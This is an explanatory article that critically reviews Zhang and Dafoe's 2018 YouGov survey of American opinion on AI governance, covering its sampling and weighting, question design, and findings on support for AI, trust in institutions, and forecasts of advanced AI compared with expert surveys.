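# Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 Survey of American Attitudes Toward AI Governance

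## Who ran the survey, and how was it done?

AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The polling company YouGov gave American adults a long questionnaire on the subject between 6 and 14 June 2018, on behalf of the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The final sample has 2,000 people. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* the following January. The results covered what Americans thought of AI in general, which of its problems they wanted managed and whom they trusted to manage them, how they saw rivalry with China, and what they expected of automation and of far more capable machines.

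Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe directed the center. Two philanthropic funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, paid for the research. The center also advised governments and companies on AI strategy, so Zhang and Dafoe had a professional stake in the topic, which is a good reason to look closely at how they found their respondents and what they asked them.

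Polls about AI existed before 2018, but most took one issue at a time. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), a conference paper based on the same interviews, cites separate studies of autonomous weapons, fairness in algorithms and facial recognition. A few larger surveys had covered a range of problems, but Zhang and Dafoe used the same wording for each one so that the answers could be compared. If one poll asks whether people oppose killer robots and another asks whether they feel uneasy about facial recognition, nobody can tell which worries people more. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast interview recorded the month the report came out, Zhang said she and Dafoe also ran the survey because earlier ones had tended to stay with narrow topics such as automation and jobs, and they wanted near-term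 and long-term problems side by side.

The survey covered so many topics that most got only a question or two. Zhang and Dafoe say they chose breadth over depth, and they call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive."

### Finding 2,000 Americans

YouGov keeps a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. Because they are not a random sample of the population, the company uses a method called sample matching to compensate. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the web version of the report's method appendix, describes the steps.

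To represent the population, YouGov drew a sample of individual records, called the "frame," from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The records are anonymous, so YouGov could not interview the people in them and instead looked for similar people on its panel. It interviewed 2,387 panelists, matched them to the frame on gender, age, race and education, and kept 2,000.

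Matching is never exact, so YouGov then weighted the respondents, counting some as more than one person and others as less. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the frame and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the frame given their age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region. A high probability, or propensity score, means that people with those characteristics are underrepresented among the respondents. YouGov divided the scores into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the frame, and weighted the respondents so that each band also held a tenth of the weighted sample. If only 8 percent of respondents fell into a band, for example, each of them would count 10/8 = 1.25 times.

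A final adjustment matched the sample to the 2016 presidential vote and to every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. These combinations form 128 cells (2 × 4 × 4 × 4), averaging fewer than 16 respondents each.

The weights changed the results very little. Support for developing AI is 40.9 percent with them and 41.3 percent without. Matching had already brought the sample close to the population on the traits that YouGov could measure.

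Zhang and Dafoe describe the survey as "nationally representative." For a volunteer panel, that phrase can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that the weighted sample has about the right proportions of women, graduates, Trump voters and so on, which the weighting ensures. The stronger meaning is that the sample has the right proportions of opinions about AI. Because weighting can't directly adjust for traits the survey didn't measure, this requires assuming that among people of the same age, sex, race, education, region and vote, those who join online panels have much the same views on AI as those who don't.

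That assumption may not hold for a survey about technology. People who never go online cannot join, and people who like computers may be more likely to. Of the 2,000 respondents, 735 reported some background in computer science or programming, a category that included anyone who had taken one college course. That may be the true national share, but if it isn't, the weighting would not correct it, since neither the matching nor the weights used familiarity with technology.

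Other pollsters pay to reduce this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey on a probability-based panel, whose organizers select people at random and invite them to join. Pew Research Center (2025) notes that it gave tablets and data plans to adults with no internet at home for its panel surveys between 2016 and 2024. These panels also need weights because some people decline the invitation, but each person's chance of being selected is known, unlike in a volunteer panel.

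The margins of error in the 2019 report don't account for any difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't. For 2,000 people picked purely at random, the margin on a percentage near 50 is about 2.2 points either way, which reflects only chance variation in who gets picked. Any difference between panel members and other people would not shrink if YouGov interviewed 20,000.

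### What the question formats bought, and what they cost

The main part of the questionnaire covers 13 "governance challenges," policy problems such as data privacy, biased hiring software or an arms race with China. Because rating all 13 would have tired people out, each of the 2,000 respondents saw five, picked at random and shown in random order. Between 738 and 807 people saw each challenge.

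Saving time this way makes the results less precise. With about 770 people, the margin of error on a percentage grows from 2.2 points to about 3.5, before accounting for weights, and some of those people answered "I don't know." Comparisons between one person's answers are even less precise. Only about 256 respondents were asked about any given pair of challenges, so there is little data on questions like whether the people who worry about surveillance also worry about autonomous weapons.

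The random draw was not always even. A separate block at the start of the survey asked each respondent about five randomly chosen global risks out of 15, so each risk should have had about 667 respondents. Food crises got 1,073, while harm from AI got 573, the fewest of the 15. This imbalance does not bias the averages if respondents were still assigned to risks at random.

Respondents answered the same three questions about each challenge: how likely it was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years, how likely it was to do so around the world, and how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully. This uniform wording, which earlier polls lacked, makes it possible to rank the 13 challenges.

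The questions were the same for each challenge, but the introductory paragraphs necessarily differed. Those on hiring and autonomous weapons mention a possible benefit as well as dangers, while the one on cyber attacks mentions only dangers. The paragraph on criminal justice mistakenly says that AI could make less biased "hiring decisions" than humans, apparently a leftover from the paragraph before it. A small gap between responses to two challenges may therefore reflect how Zhang and Dafoe described them as much as what people think of the problems.

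Several questions came from older surveys. Zhang and Dafoe took a statement about the careful management of robots and AI from the European Union's 2017 Eurobarometer, and one about automation and jobs from surveys that the US National Science Foundation ran between 1983 and 2003. They adapted the list of global risks from the World Economic Forum. Reusing questions allows comparisons with other countries and decades, which new questions don't. It also carries over flaws in the originals, such as asking people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to draw agreement. The questions and methods rarely match exactly. For example, the National Science Foundation interviewed people by telephone and asked about "computers and factory automation," while the 2018 survey ran online and asked about "automation and AI."

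Zhang and Dafoe also included five survey experiments, in which respondents were randomly assigned to see different versions of a question or text. For instance, some rated American AI research and others rated China's. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups' answers larger than chance would produce must come from what they read. This is the strongest kind of evidence in the survey, and it depends much less than the headline percentages do on how well the panel represents the country. Its main weakness is that the groups are small. Most of the experiments split the sample into four groups of about 500, so when percentages are near 50, two groups have to differ by roughly six points before the gap can be distinguished from chance. A wording could therefore have a modest effect even where Zhang and Dafoe found none.

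The last format to understand is the probability scale. Respondents chose among seven ranges, each with a verbal label, and Zhang and Dafoe coded most answers at the midpoint of the range:

| Answer | Range | Coded as |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | less than 5% | 2.5% |
| Unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 20–40% | 30% |
| Equally likely as unlikely | 40–60% | 50% |
| Somewhat likely | 60–80% | 70% |
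| Likely | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Very likely | more than 95% | 97.5% |

Most people find it easier to choose a labeled range than to come up with a number. But the scale can't record very small probabilities, so a respondent who gives a catastrophe one chance in 10,000 is counted in the average as giving it one in 40. The layout may also pull answers toward the middle option. Zhang and Dafoe raise this possibility when they discuss the global risks, where the average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would occur within a decade. They advise against taking the likelihoods literally. It is safer to use the scale to rank problems than to estimate how probable people think each one is.

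### Rules for the analysis

A survey this broad allows thousands of comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. To guard against picking those out afterwards, researchers can pre-register their analysis, which means publishing the plan before they look at the data. Zhang and Dafoe filed their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. In the 2019 report, they describe the analysis as pre-registered without qualification, but in their 2020 paper they write that they pre-registered "nearly all" of it. There they label as exploratory a regression that tests whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI.

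Zhang and Dafoe also adopted a set of rules from Donald Green's research group at Columbia University. Coppock and Green explain in *Green-Lab-SOP* that these rules are defaults for decisions that a pre-analysis plan leaves open.

Zhang and Dafoe followed those rules in handling "don't know" answers. Almost every question offered that option, and often between a tenth and a quarter of respondents chose it. The toplines, which are tables showing the share of respondents who chose each answer, list "don't know" separately. For averages and regressions, Zhang and Dafoe replaced "don't know" answers and skipped questions with the average of everyone else's answers. If more than 10 percent of answers were missing, they also added a variable marking the respondents whose answers were missing.

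About 87 percent of the respondents who saw the item on biased hiring gave a probability for the United States, and their answers average roughly 60 percent. Assigning that average to the other respondents keeps everyone in the calculation without changing the average, but it makes opinion look less spread out than it is. It also shrinks the effects measured in an experiment. If a quarter of each group said "don't know" and all of them receive the same number, the gap between the groups becomes a quarter smaller. The method can also add a value that no respondent could have chosen, which is where the survey's much-quoted median forecast of 54 percent comes from.

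A more serious problem is the assumption that undecided people would, if pressed, answer like the rest. The University of Vermont's *Missing Part Two*, a teaching page on missing data, explains that if people with depression are less willing to report their mental state, the average among those who do report will be wrong, and the only way to correct it is to model who doesn't report. Similarly, people who say "I don't know" about AI may know less about it than those who answer, and may lean a different way. The toplines are the better guide wherever a large share of people say "I don't know."

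Zhang and Dafoe used robust standard errors to calculate their margins of error. Unlike the textbook formula, these do not assume that answers vary equally within every group. They also clustered the standard errors by respondent because one person's five ratings are not independent. For example, someone who finds everything very important will give all five items a high rating.

That leaves the problem of running many tests. Zhang and Dafoe checked, for each of the 13 challenges, whether people thought it likelier to affect the world than the United States. By convention a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Run 13 independent tests by that standard where no real differences exist, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the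 number of tests:

0.05 / 13 ≈ 0.004

Twelve of the 13 differences are significant at the 0.05 level, and 11 are significant at 0.004. Data privacy, with a p-value of 0.010, misses the stricter threshold, while criminal justice, at 0.003, narrowly meets it. The report therefore lists data privacy as an exception, along with the safety of self-driving cars. The data privacy estimate is still 1.7 points higher for the world than for the United States, whereas the difference for self-driving cars is slightly negative and far from significant.

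Zhang and Dafoe applied the same correction to ten tests of how people understand technical terms, but not to the regressions on demographic groups. Those regressions have 19 coefficients each and use the ordinary significance thresholds, so results that only just reach significance there deserve less confidence.

The report includes the full wording of the questions, with weighted and unweighted percentages and raw counts for nearly all of them. The data and the code that produced the report are public on Harvard Dataverse, an online archive.

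### Were people paying attention?

The median respondent finished in 13 minutes, but the mean was 105 minutes because a few people left the questionnaire open for a very long time. If 95 percent had taken 13 minutes each, the other 5 percent would have averaged about 31 hours. These long absences are probably harmless. Rushing is a bigger concern, and one question happened to reveal it.

Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a list of ten technologies and asked which of them use robotics. Only 68 percent ticked "industrial robots," and 62 percent ticked "social robots." These figures seem implausibly low, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people were not reading the list. They tested this by relating the number of boxes each person ticked to the time that person took and to how far that time was from the median.

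Zhang and Dafoe conclude that both very fast and very slow respondents were inattentive, but their coefficients support this only for the fast ones. Each extra minute spent on the survey adds 0.14 ticked boxes, and each minute away from the median, in either direction, subtracts 0.14. These effects cancel out for respondents slower than the median but add up for faster ones, so a person who finished in five minutes ticked about two fewer boxes than one who took 13.

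Zhang and Dafoe kept all 2,000 respondents in the analysis, regardless of how quickly they answered. People who hurry through a checklist leave boxes blank, so the report's finding that Americans underestimate how many everyday products use AI must partly reflect those blanks. On the rating scales, hurried answers can't be distinguished from considered ones.

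## What did Americans think of AI, its problems and the institutions in charge of it?

In June 2018, 41 percent of Americans supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it. Another 28 percent took neither side, and 10 percent said they didn't know. Only 13 percent were strongly in favor, and only 9 percent were strongly against.

Before answering, all respondents read a short definition of AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, followed by five examples drawn at random from a list of 14. Most of the 14 are helpful or harmless, such as blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer. One or two might bother people, such as identifying them from their photos, but none is a weapon. The 41 percent therefore measures support for AI among people who had just read a fairly favorable introduction to it.

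Other polls of the time found higher support. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which 51 percent supported continuing AI research and 31 percent opposed it. The remaining 18 percent took no side, compared with 37 percent in the 2018 survey. Among people who took a side, support was similar, at 62 percent in the Morning Consult poll and 65 percent in the 2018 survey.

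### Who supported AI

Support varied widely between groups. Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression that included all the demographic traits at once, to compare, for example, men and women of the same age, education and income. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the web version of the report's statistical appendix, gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically fall from the average.

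| Comparison | Support for developing AI | Difference with other traits held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science or programming experience vs. none | 58% vs. 31% | 0.30 |
| Four-year degree vs. high school or less | 57% vs. 29% | 0.18 |
| Men vs. women | 47% vs. 35% | 0.17 |
| Income over $100,000 vs. under $30,000 | 59% vs. 33% | 0.16 |

All four differences remain statistically significant, but the income difference only barely, since its coefficient is about twice its standard error. One standard deviation is about 1.1 points on the five-point answer scale, so even the difference for programming experience is only a third of a point. Much of the raw gap between graduates and other people must arise because graduates also tend to earn more and to have taken a computing course.

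In the regression, support was also higher among Democrats than Republicans, among people with no religion than Christians, and among adults under 38 than those aged 38 to 72. Race and employment status made no detectable difference. Neither did a computer science or engineering degree, but everyone with such a degree also counts as having computing experience, so that coefficient measures only what the degree adds beyond that experience.

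Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less keen on AI, because women, low earners and people with little education tend to hold such jobs in rich countries. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how easily respondents' jobs could be automated. The gap between men and women may have little to do with work. In earlier American polling that Zhang and Dafoe cite, women were more likely than men to oppose nuclear power plants and fracking, and to think genetically modified food unsafe.

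### What people counted as AI

The checklist that revealed hurried answering was meant to test what people understood by "AI" and related terms. Each respondent was given one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked the products they thought used it. The questionnaire did not define the terms. According to Zhang and Dafoe, all ten products on the list use AI or machine learning.

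Of the 493 people whose question used the word "AI," 64 percent said social robots use it, 63 percent said virtual assistants such as Siri do, and 56 percent said driverless cars do. Fewer said the same of Google Search (36 percent), Google Translate (29 percent), and recommendations from Netflix or Amazon (28 percent).

The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, the web version of the chapter on these results, offers three explanations: careless answering, ignorance of how the products work, and the "AI effect," in which people stop calling something AI once it is commonplace. Careless answering certainly lowered the figures, but it can't explain why so many more people ticked Siri than Google Search, or why 52 percent of those given the word "automation" ticked Google Search. The words were assigned at random, so careless people should be about equally common in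 each group. The AI effect fits Google Search well but Siri badly, since Siri was commonplace too. Many people seem to have reserved the term "AI" for machines that talk to them or steer themselves.

The definition of AI that respondents read before the support question may have affected the 41 percent figure. Without a definition, many would have pictured robots and talking assistants, but the one they read may have listed spam filters and predicted search terms instead. Polls that ask about "AI" without examples probably measure opinion about a different set of technologies.

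### Careful management

The survey's most lopsided result was on the Eurobarometer statement that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management." In the survey, 82 percent of Americans agreed and 6 percent disagreed. In the EU in 2017, 88 percent agreed and 7 percent disagreed.

The American version was an experiment with three wordings of the statement. Agreement was 84 percent when the statement named AI alone and about 82 percent when it named robots alone or both together, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*, a policy brief that Zhang wrote, gives 84 percent, while the 2019 report pools the three wordings and gives 82.

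Among people who gave an opinion, about 93 percent in both the United States and the EU agreed that AI and robots require careful management. But 12 percent of Americans said "don't know," against 5 percent in the EU. The United States therefore ranks lower when all responses are counted, below every EU country except Hungary and Romania, but this doesn't show that Americans were less worried. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) repeated the statement, and the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) puts agreement at 84 percent.

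The 82 percent agreement that AI should be carefully managed rules out widespread indifference, but it can't show support for any particular law. Someone who wants to ban facial recognition can agree with the statement, and so can someone who thinks companies already manage AI carefully enough. People would probably say the same of almost any powerful technology, and the agree-or-disagree format probably inflates the figure.

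### Thirteen problems, all of them important

The survey also asked more specific questions about 13 governance challenges. Respondents estimated how likely each was to affect Americans in the next ten years and rated its importance from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). The table shows the four challenges they thought most likely, plus two about the safety of AI systems themselves.

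| Governance challenge | Likelihood in the US | Average importance (0–3) | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 59% |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 2.53 | 58% |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 64% |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 2.59 | 62% |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 | 56% |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 | 53% |

"Digital manipulation" means using AI to spread fake or harmful content online. "Value alignment" means making sure AI systems are safe and act in line with human values.

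Zhang and Dafoe note that the news media were widely covering the top four challenges at the time. People gave the next six, including self-driving cars, unemployment and biased hiring, likelihoods of 60 to 62 percent. They put autonomous weapons, bias in criminal justice and critical systems failures at about 55 percent. They thought autonomous weapons were 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect the world than the United States, by far the largest such gap, perhaps because they expected armies to use these weapons in wars abroad.

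The average importance ratings of the 13 barely differ, ranging from 2.47 to 2.62, or 5 percent of the scale. Replacing "don't know" answers with an average narrowed the range slightly, but it is still only 2.46 to 2.63 among people who gave a rating. Ranking the 13 by importance makes these small differences look much larger than they are.

The format probably contributed to this. Each item's heading is a worthy goal, such as "Protect data privacy" or "Make sure autonomous vehicles are safe," and respondents could call every goal very important because they never had to choose between goals or say what they would give up for them. For each item, more than half of respondents chose the top answer, which also left little room for any problem to stand out.

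Importance ratings differed more between groups of respondents than between issues. Zhang and Dafoe report that 85 percent of people aged 73 and over considered each issue very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. In the regression, which holds other traits constant and uses biased hiring as its baseline item, being 73 or over adds 0.44 points to the rating and having a computer science or engineering degree subtracts 0.35. Each effect is more than twice the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the 13 issues.

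The text of the 2019 report also describes programming experience as a strong predictor of these ratings, but the coefficient for experience is −0.01. The pattern is reversed for support for AI, where experience is a predictor and the degree adds nothing detectable.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that older people may support AI less because they take its problems more seriously. That could be right, but older people rated nearly every item as more important, from medical diagnosis to killer robots, so the gap might partly exist because they are more willing to call any problem very important. Asking respondents to rate a few problems unrelated to AI on the same scale would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

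### Why did a catastrophe rate below an abstract problem?

Respondents rated critical AI systems failure the least important of the 13 items, at 2.47. Its description covers AI in the military, power grids and hospital networks, and ends with some people's worry that a failure or accident could kill 10 percent or more of all humans. Respondents rated value alignment higher, at 2.55, although its description is much vaguer. It mentions systems that might unintentionally act against their users' values, "such as physically harming people."

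Zhang and Dafoe think people gave the catastrophe a low importance rating because they considered it unlikely. If so, the ratings reflect both how bad and how likely people thought an outcome was, and a low rating doesn't mean that they were relaxed about it.

The other ratings only modestly support this explanation. Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between likelihood in the United States and importance is about 0.4, so problems that respondents considered likelier tended to rate as more important. But autonomous weapons rated lowest for likelihood and third-highest for importance.

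Respondents put the likelihood of critical failures at 55 percent and that of alignment problems at 60 percent. This gap is also too small to offset the difference between 700 million deaths and harm to individual users. If people had multiplied probability by severity, critical failures would have come first by a huge margin.

A better explanation may be that most respondents were rating something milder than a catastrophe. Many probably had something like a long power cut in mind. The death toll comes in the last sentence of the paragraph, as something "some worry" about, and the likelihood question covers only effects on "large numbers of people." It is hard to believe that the average American gave better than even odds to an event that would kill a tenth of humanity within ten years. Some respondents may also have found the death toll so far-fetched that they took the whole item less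 seriously. That would be a kind of discounting, but the likelihood figures don't measure it.

The headings may also have affected people's answers. "Prevent critical AI systems failures" sounds technical, while the alignment item describes AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values," a goal that is very hard to call unimportant.

The gap between the two items may also be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the toplines, it is about two standard errors, which would just count as significant if this were the only planned comparison. But 13 items make 78 possible pairs, and about four of those would pass the same test by chance if people saw no difference between any of the items. An experiment could settle the matter by showing some respondents the paragraph with its final sentence and others the same paragraph without it. Until then, the result is poor evidence that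 Americans care more about alignment than about catastrophe, or the reverse.

### Whom did people trust?

Respondents rated their confidence in various institutions to *develop* AI in the best interests of the public and, in a separate question, to *manage* its development and use. Each question listed 15 institutions, only some of which appeared on both lists. The table gives the share of respondents with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence.

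| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked |
| US military | 49% | not asked |
| Tech companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| A non-profit such as OpenAI | 40% | not asked |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Partnership on AI | not asked | 39% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% |
| US federal government | not asked | 27% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

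OpenAI was still a non-profit in June 2018. The Partnership on AI is an association of companies, academics and civil society groups. These percentages come from the survey's toplines. For managing AI, the text of the 2019 report gives figures one point lower for both tech companies (41 percent) and the federal government (26 percent).

No institution had the confidence of a clear majority. The military's often-quoted high score is for building AI. Respondents weren't asked whether the military should oversee AI, so the survey can't show that Americans would prefer it to civilian regulators. Google and Microsoft both scored lower on managing AI than on developing it, which suggests that at least some respondents distinguished between the two questions.

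"Don't know" answers also affect these comparisons, because about one person in five gave that answer for the less familiar bodies, compared with about one in eight for tech companies. Among people who gave an opinion, 48 percent trusted tech companies to manage AI, the same share as for the Partnership on AI. Tech companies' lead over the federal government was about 15 points whether or not "don't know" answers are included.

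That lead doesn't show that Americans wanted companies to regulate themselves. In a policy brief for Brookings, Zhang pairs it with a Pew finding that 51 percent of Americans wanted tech companies regulated more than they were. People can want rules and still doubt the government that would write them. The ranking also resembles the general reputations of these institutions, so people who had thought very little about AI could have produced it. In a 2016 Pew survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, large majorities trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73 percent had little or no confidence in elected officials.

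Facebook came last on both questions, and 41 percent of respondents had no confidence in it at all to develop AI. The survey came soon after a leak of Facebook users' data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of users, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the leak on 10 and 11 April 2018. The firm announced its closure on 2 May, five weeks before the survey began.

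The scandal can't be the whole explanation, however. In July 2017, before the scandal, Zhang and Dafoe ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents already had much less confidence in Facebook than in other institutions. Workers on that site aren't a representative sample, so the pilot can't show how much the scandal added to the distrust.

### Does distrust turn people against AI?

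Research on earlier technologies suggests that trust in institutions might affect support for AI. People who trust scientists and regulators are more accepting of genetically modified food, and Americans with little confidence in the business leaders behind nanotechnology see it as riskier. But in the exploratory regression in their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe report that trust in the institutions that develop or manage AI did not predict support for developing it. They note that their questions covered only whether institutions would serve the public interest, not other parts of trust such as competence and honesty.

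A more basic problem is that the published tables don't make clear whether the regression measured trust at all. Zhang and Dafoe sorted the institutions into four types and used "others," such as universities and non-profits, as the baseline. The tables give one coefficient each for corporate, international and US government institutions, all between −0.03 and 0.02 and none significant. They give no coefficient for how much confidence a respondent expressed.

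The size of the model adds to the doubt. It has 79 terms, which is exactly what three institution types, 19 demographic variables and every combination of the two would produce:

3 + 19 + (3 × 19) = 79

If that is the model, it compares support for AI between people randomly assigned to rate more companies and people randomly assigned to rate more universities and non-profits. The coefficients would then be close to zero whether or not trust matters. The three variables may include the trust scores in a way the tables don't show, which someone should be able to check using the public data and code. As published, the result is weak evidence that AI departs from the pattern seen with genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

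## What did Americans expect of advanced AI, rivalry with China and automation?

Zhang and Dafoe defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today, excluding jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Asked how likely such machines were to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, respondents gave median estimates of 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068.

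In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave an even chance of advanced AI by 2061, a much later date than the public's. Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the same method as Grace's team, which fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. This gave an even chance by 2026. However, the earliest year respondents considered was 2028, so the 2026 date is an extrapolation from the fitted curves.

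### Where the 54 percent comes from

Zhang and Dafoe filled in the average, 54 percent, for people who said "don't know." None of the seven answers on the scale has that value. The table sorts the answers for 2028 by the value each received.

| Answer for 2028 | Coded as | Share of sample | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Unlikely | 12.5% | 8.2% | 12.7% |
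| Somewhat unlikely | 30% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Equally likely as unlikely | 50% | 20.3% | 47.8% |
| Don't know or skipped | 54% | 13.0% | 60.8% |
| Somewhat likely | 70% | 21.1% | 81.9% |
| Likely | 87.5% | 10.7% | 92.6% |
| Very likely | 97.5% | 7.4% | 100% |

The "median respondent" who supposedly predicted 54 percent made no prediction, according to a calculation from the published topline. About 48 percent of the sample chose the 40–60 percent range or something lower, so the halfway point of this list falls among the 13 percent who gave no forecast. Without them, the median answer is the 40–60 percent range.

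The median forecast for 2038 is also a filled-in average, but at 70.4 percent it is almost identical to a real answer. The 2068 median is an answer that people chose.

The difference between 50 and 54 percent hardly matters. A better reason not to take the number literally is that respondents gave similar answers about almost everything. Their average for the 15 global risks at the start of the questionnaire was 56 percent. Respondents who answered about 50 percent may have thought the odds were even, but they may also have had no idea.

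### Do the definitions explain the gap with experts?

Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts, the research group that runs their survey series, defines it as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this accounts for the gap, because the gap is so large and because their 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk produced similar forecasts, with medians of 44 percent by 2027, 62 percent by 2037 and 83 percent by 2067. They describe the pilot as using the definition from Grace's survey, but the question they print refers to computers with "the intelligence of an average human being," which is again the looser standard. The pilot is therefore evidence that the result can be repeated, but not that it would hold under a stricter definition.

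Wording can also make a larger difference than they assume. When Grace's team surveyed AI researchers again in 2023, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

Older expert forecasts also suggest that definitions matter. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much closer to the standard in the 2018 survey. The median expert gave an even chance of such machines by about 2040–2050.

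The best evidence that the gap is real comes from a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Zhang and Dafoe cite. Walsh surveyed AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. The median expert gave an even chance of advanced AI by 2061, and the median reader by 2039. The readers were not a random sample, but the comparison suggests that laypeople expected it sooner than experts, perhaps by two decades rather than the 35 years between 2026 and 2061.

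### How far have experts moved?

The 2061 figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 2047 date from the 2023 survey but warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about their field. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022, so almost all of the change since 2016 happened in a single year.

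The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026. Its expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. They forecast when most panelists would agree that "artificial general intelligence" exists. This means a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

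The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that such a system arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date by which it has an even chance of arriving is later, at roughly 2057 if one interpolates between the median and the panel's 75 percent date of 2065. The old figure of 2061 came from a different panel and used a different definition, so its closeness to 2057 doesn't show that experts' forecasts have barely changed.

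Six forecasters expect dramatic change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast covers only one kind of work and relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at the company Anthropic.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated that progress and the general public had done so more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success in 2030, and the median member of the public expected this in 2037. So the public doesn't always expect AI soonest, and the 2018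 result may depend heavily on the question and the answer scale.

### Support for advanced AI, and fear of it

Americans supported high-level machine intelligence less than AI in general, by an average of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. About 31 percent supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27 percent opposed it, while 29 percent took neither side and 12 percent didn't know. People who supported AI in general also tended to support high-level machine intelligence, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two.

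Men, high earners and people with programming experience were again more favorable, but no demographic group had a majority in support. Even in households earning over $100,000, only 47 percent were in favor. A college degree predicted support for AI in general but made no difference here with other traits held constant. Zhang and Dafoe point out that women were less supportive than men, at 25 percent against 39 percent, although some writers had argued that it is mainly men who worry about advanced AI.

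About 34 percent of respondents expected such machines to be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction." About 27 percent expected them to be good (the 2019 report's rounded shares add up to 26), including 5 percent who chose "extremely good." Only 27 percent opposed developing the machines, so at least 7 percent of the sample expected harm but didn't oppose development. The survey had no question about why, but perhaps they thought nobody could stop it.

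The 12 percent figure is the share of people who expected an extremely bad outcome, and the question's wording doesn't separate those who had extinction in mind from those who imagined something milder. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers instead gave a probability to each outcome, and on average they put 9 percent on "extremely bad" and 27 percent on "extremely good." The 12 percent and 9 percent figures therefore measure different things. Someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance and a good future 90 percent would be worried by most standards, but would have told YouGov that they expected a good outcome.

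Many researchers hold roughly that view. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

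### Why did AI rank so low among global risks?

Respondents considered 15 global risks, each defined as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. They estimated the chance that each would happen within ten years and rated its impact from 0 ("minimal") to 4 ("catastrophic").

AI ranked near the bottom on both measures. Its average likelihood was 45 percent, tied for last with synthetic biology, and its average impact was 2.29, above only the failure to address climate change. Natural disasters, by comparison, averaged 69 percent and 2.87.

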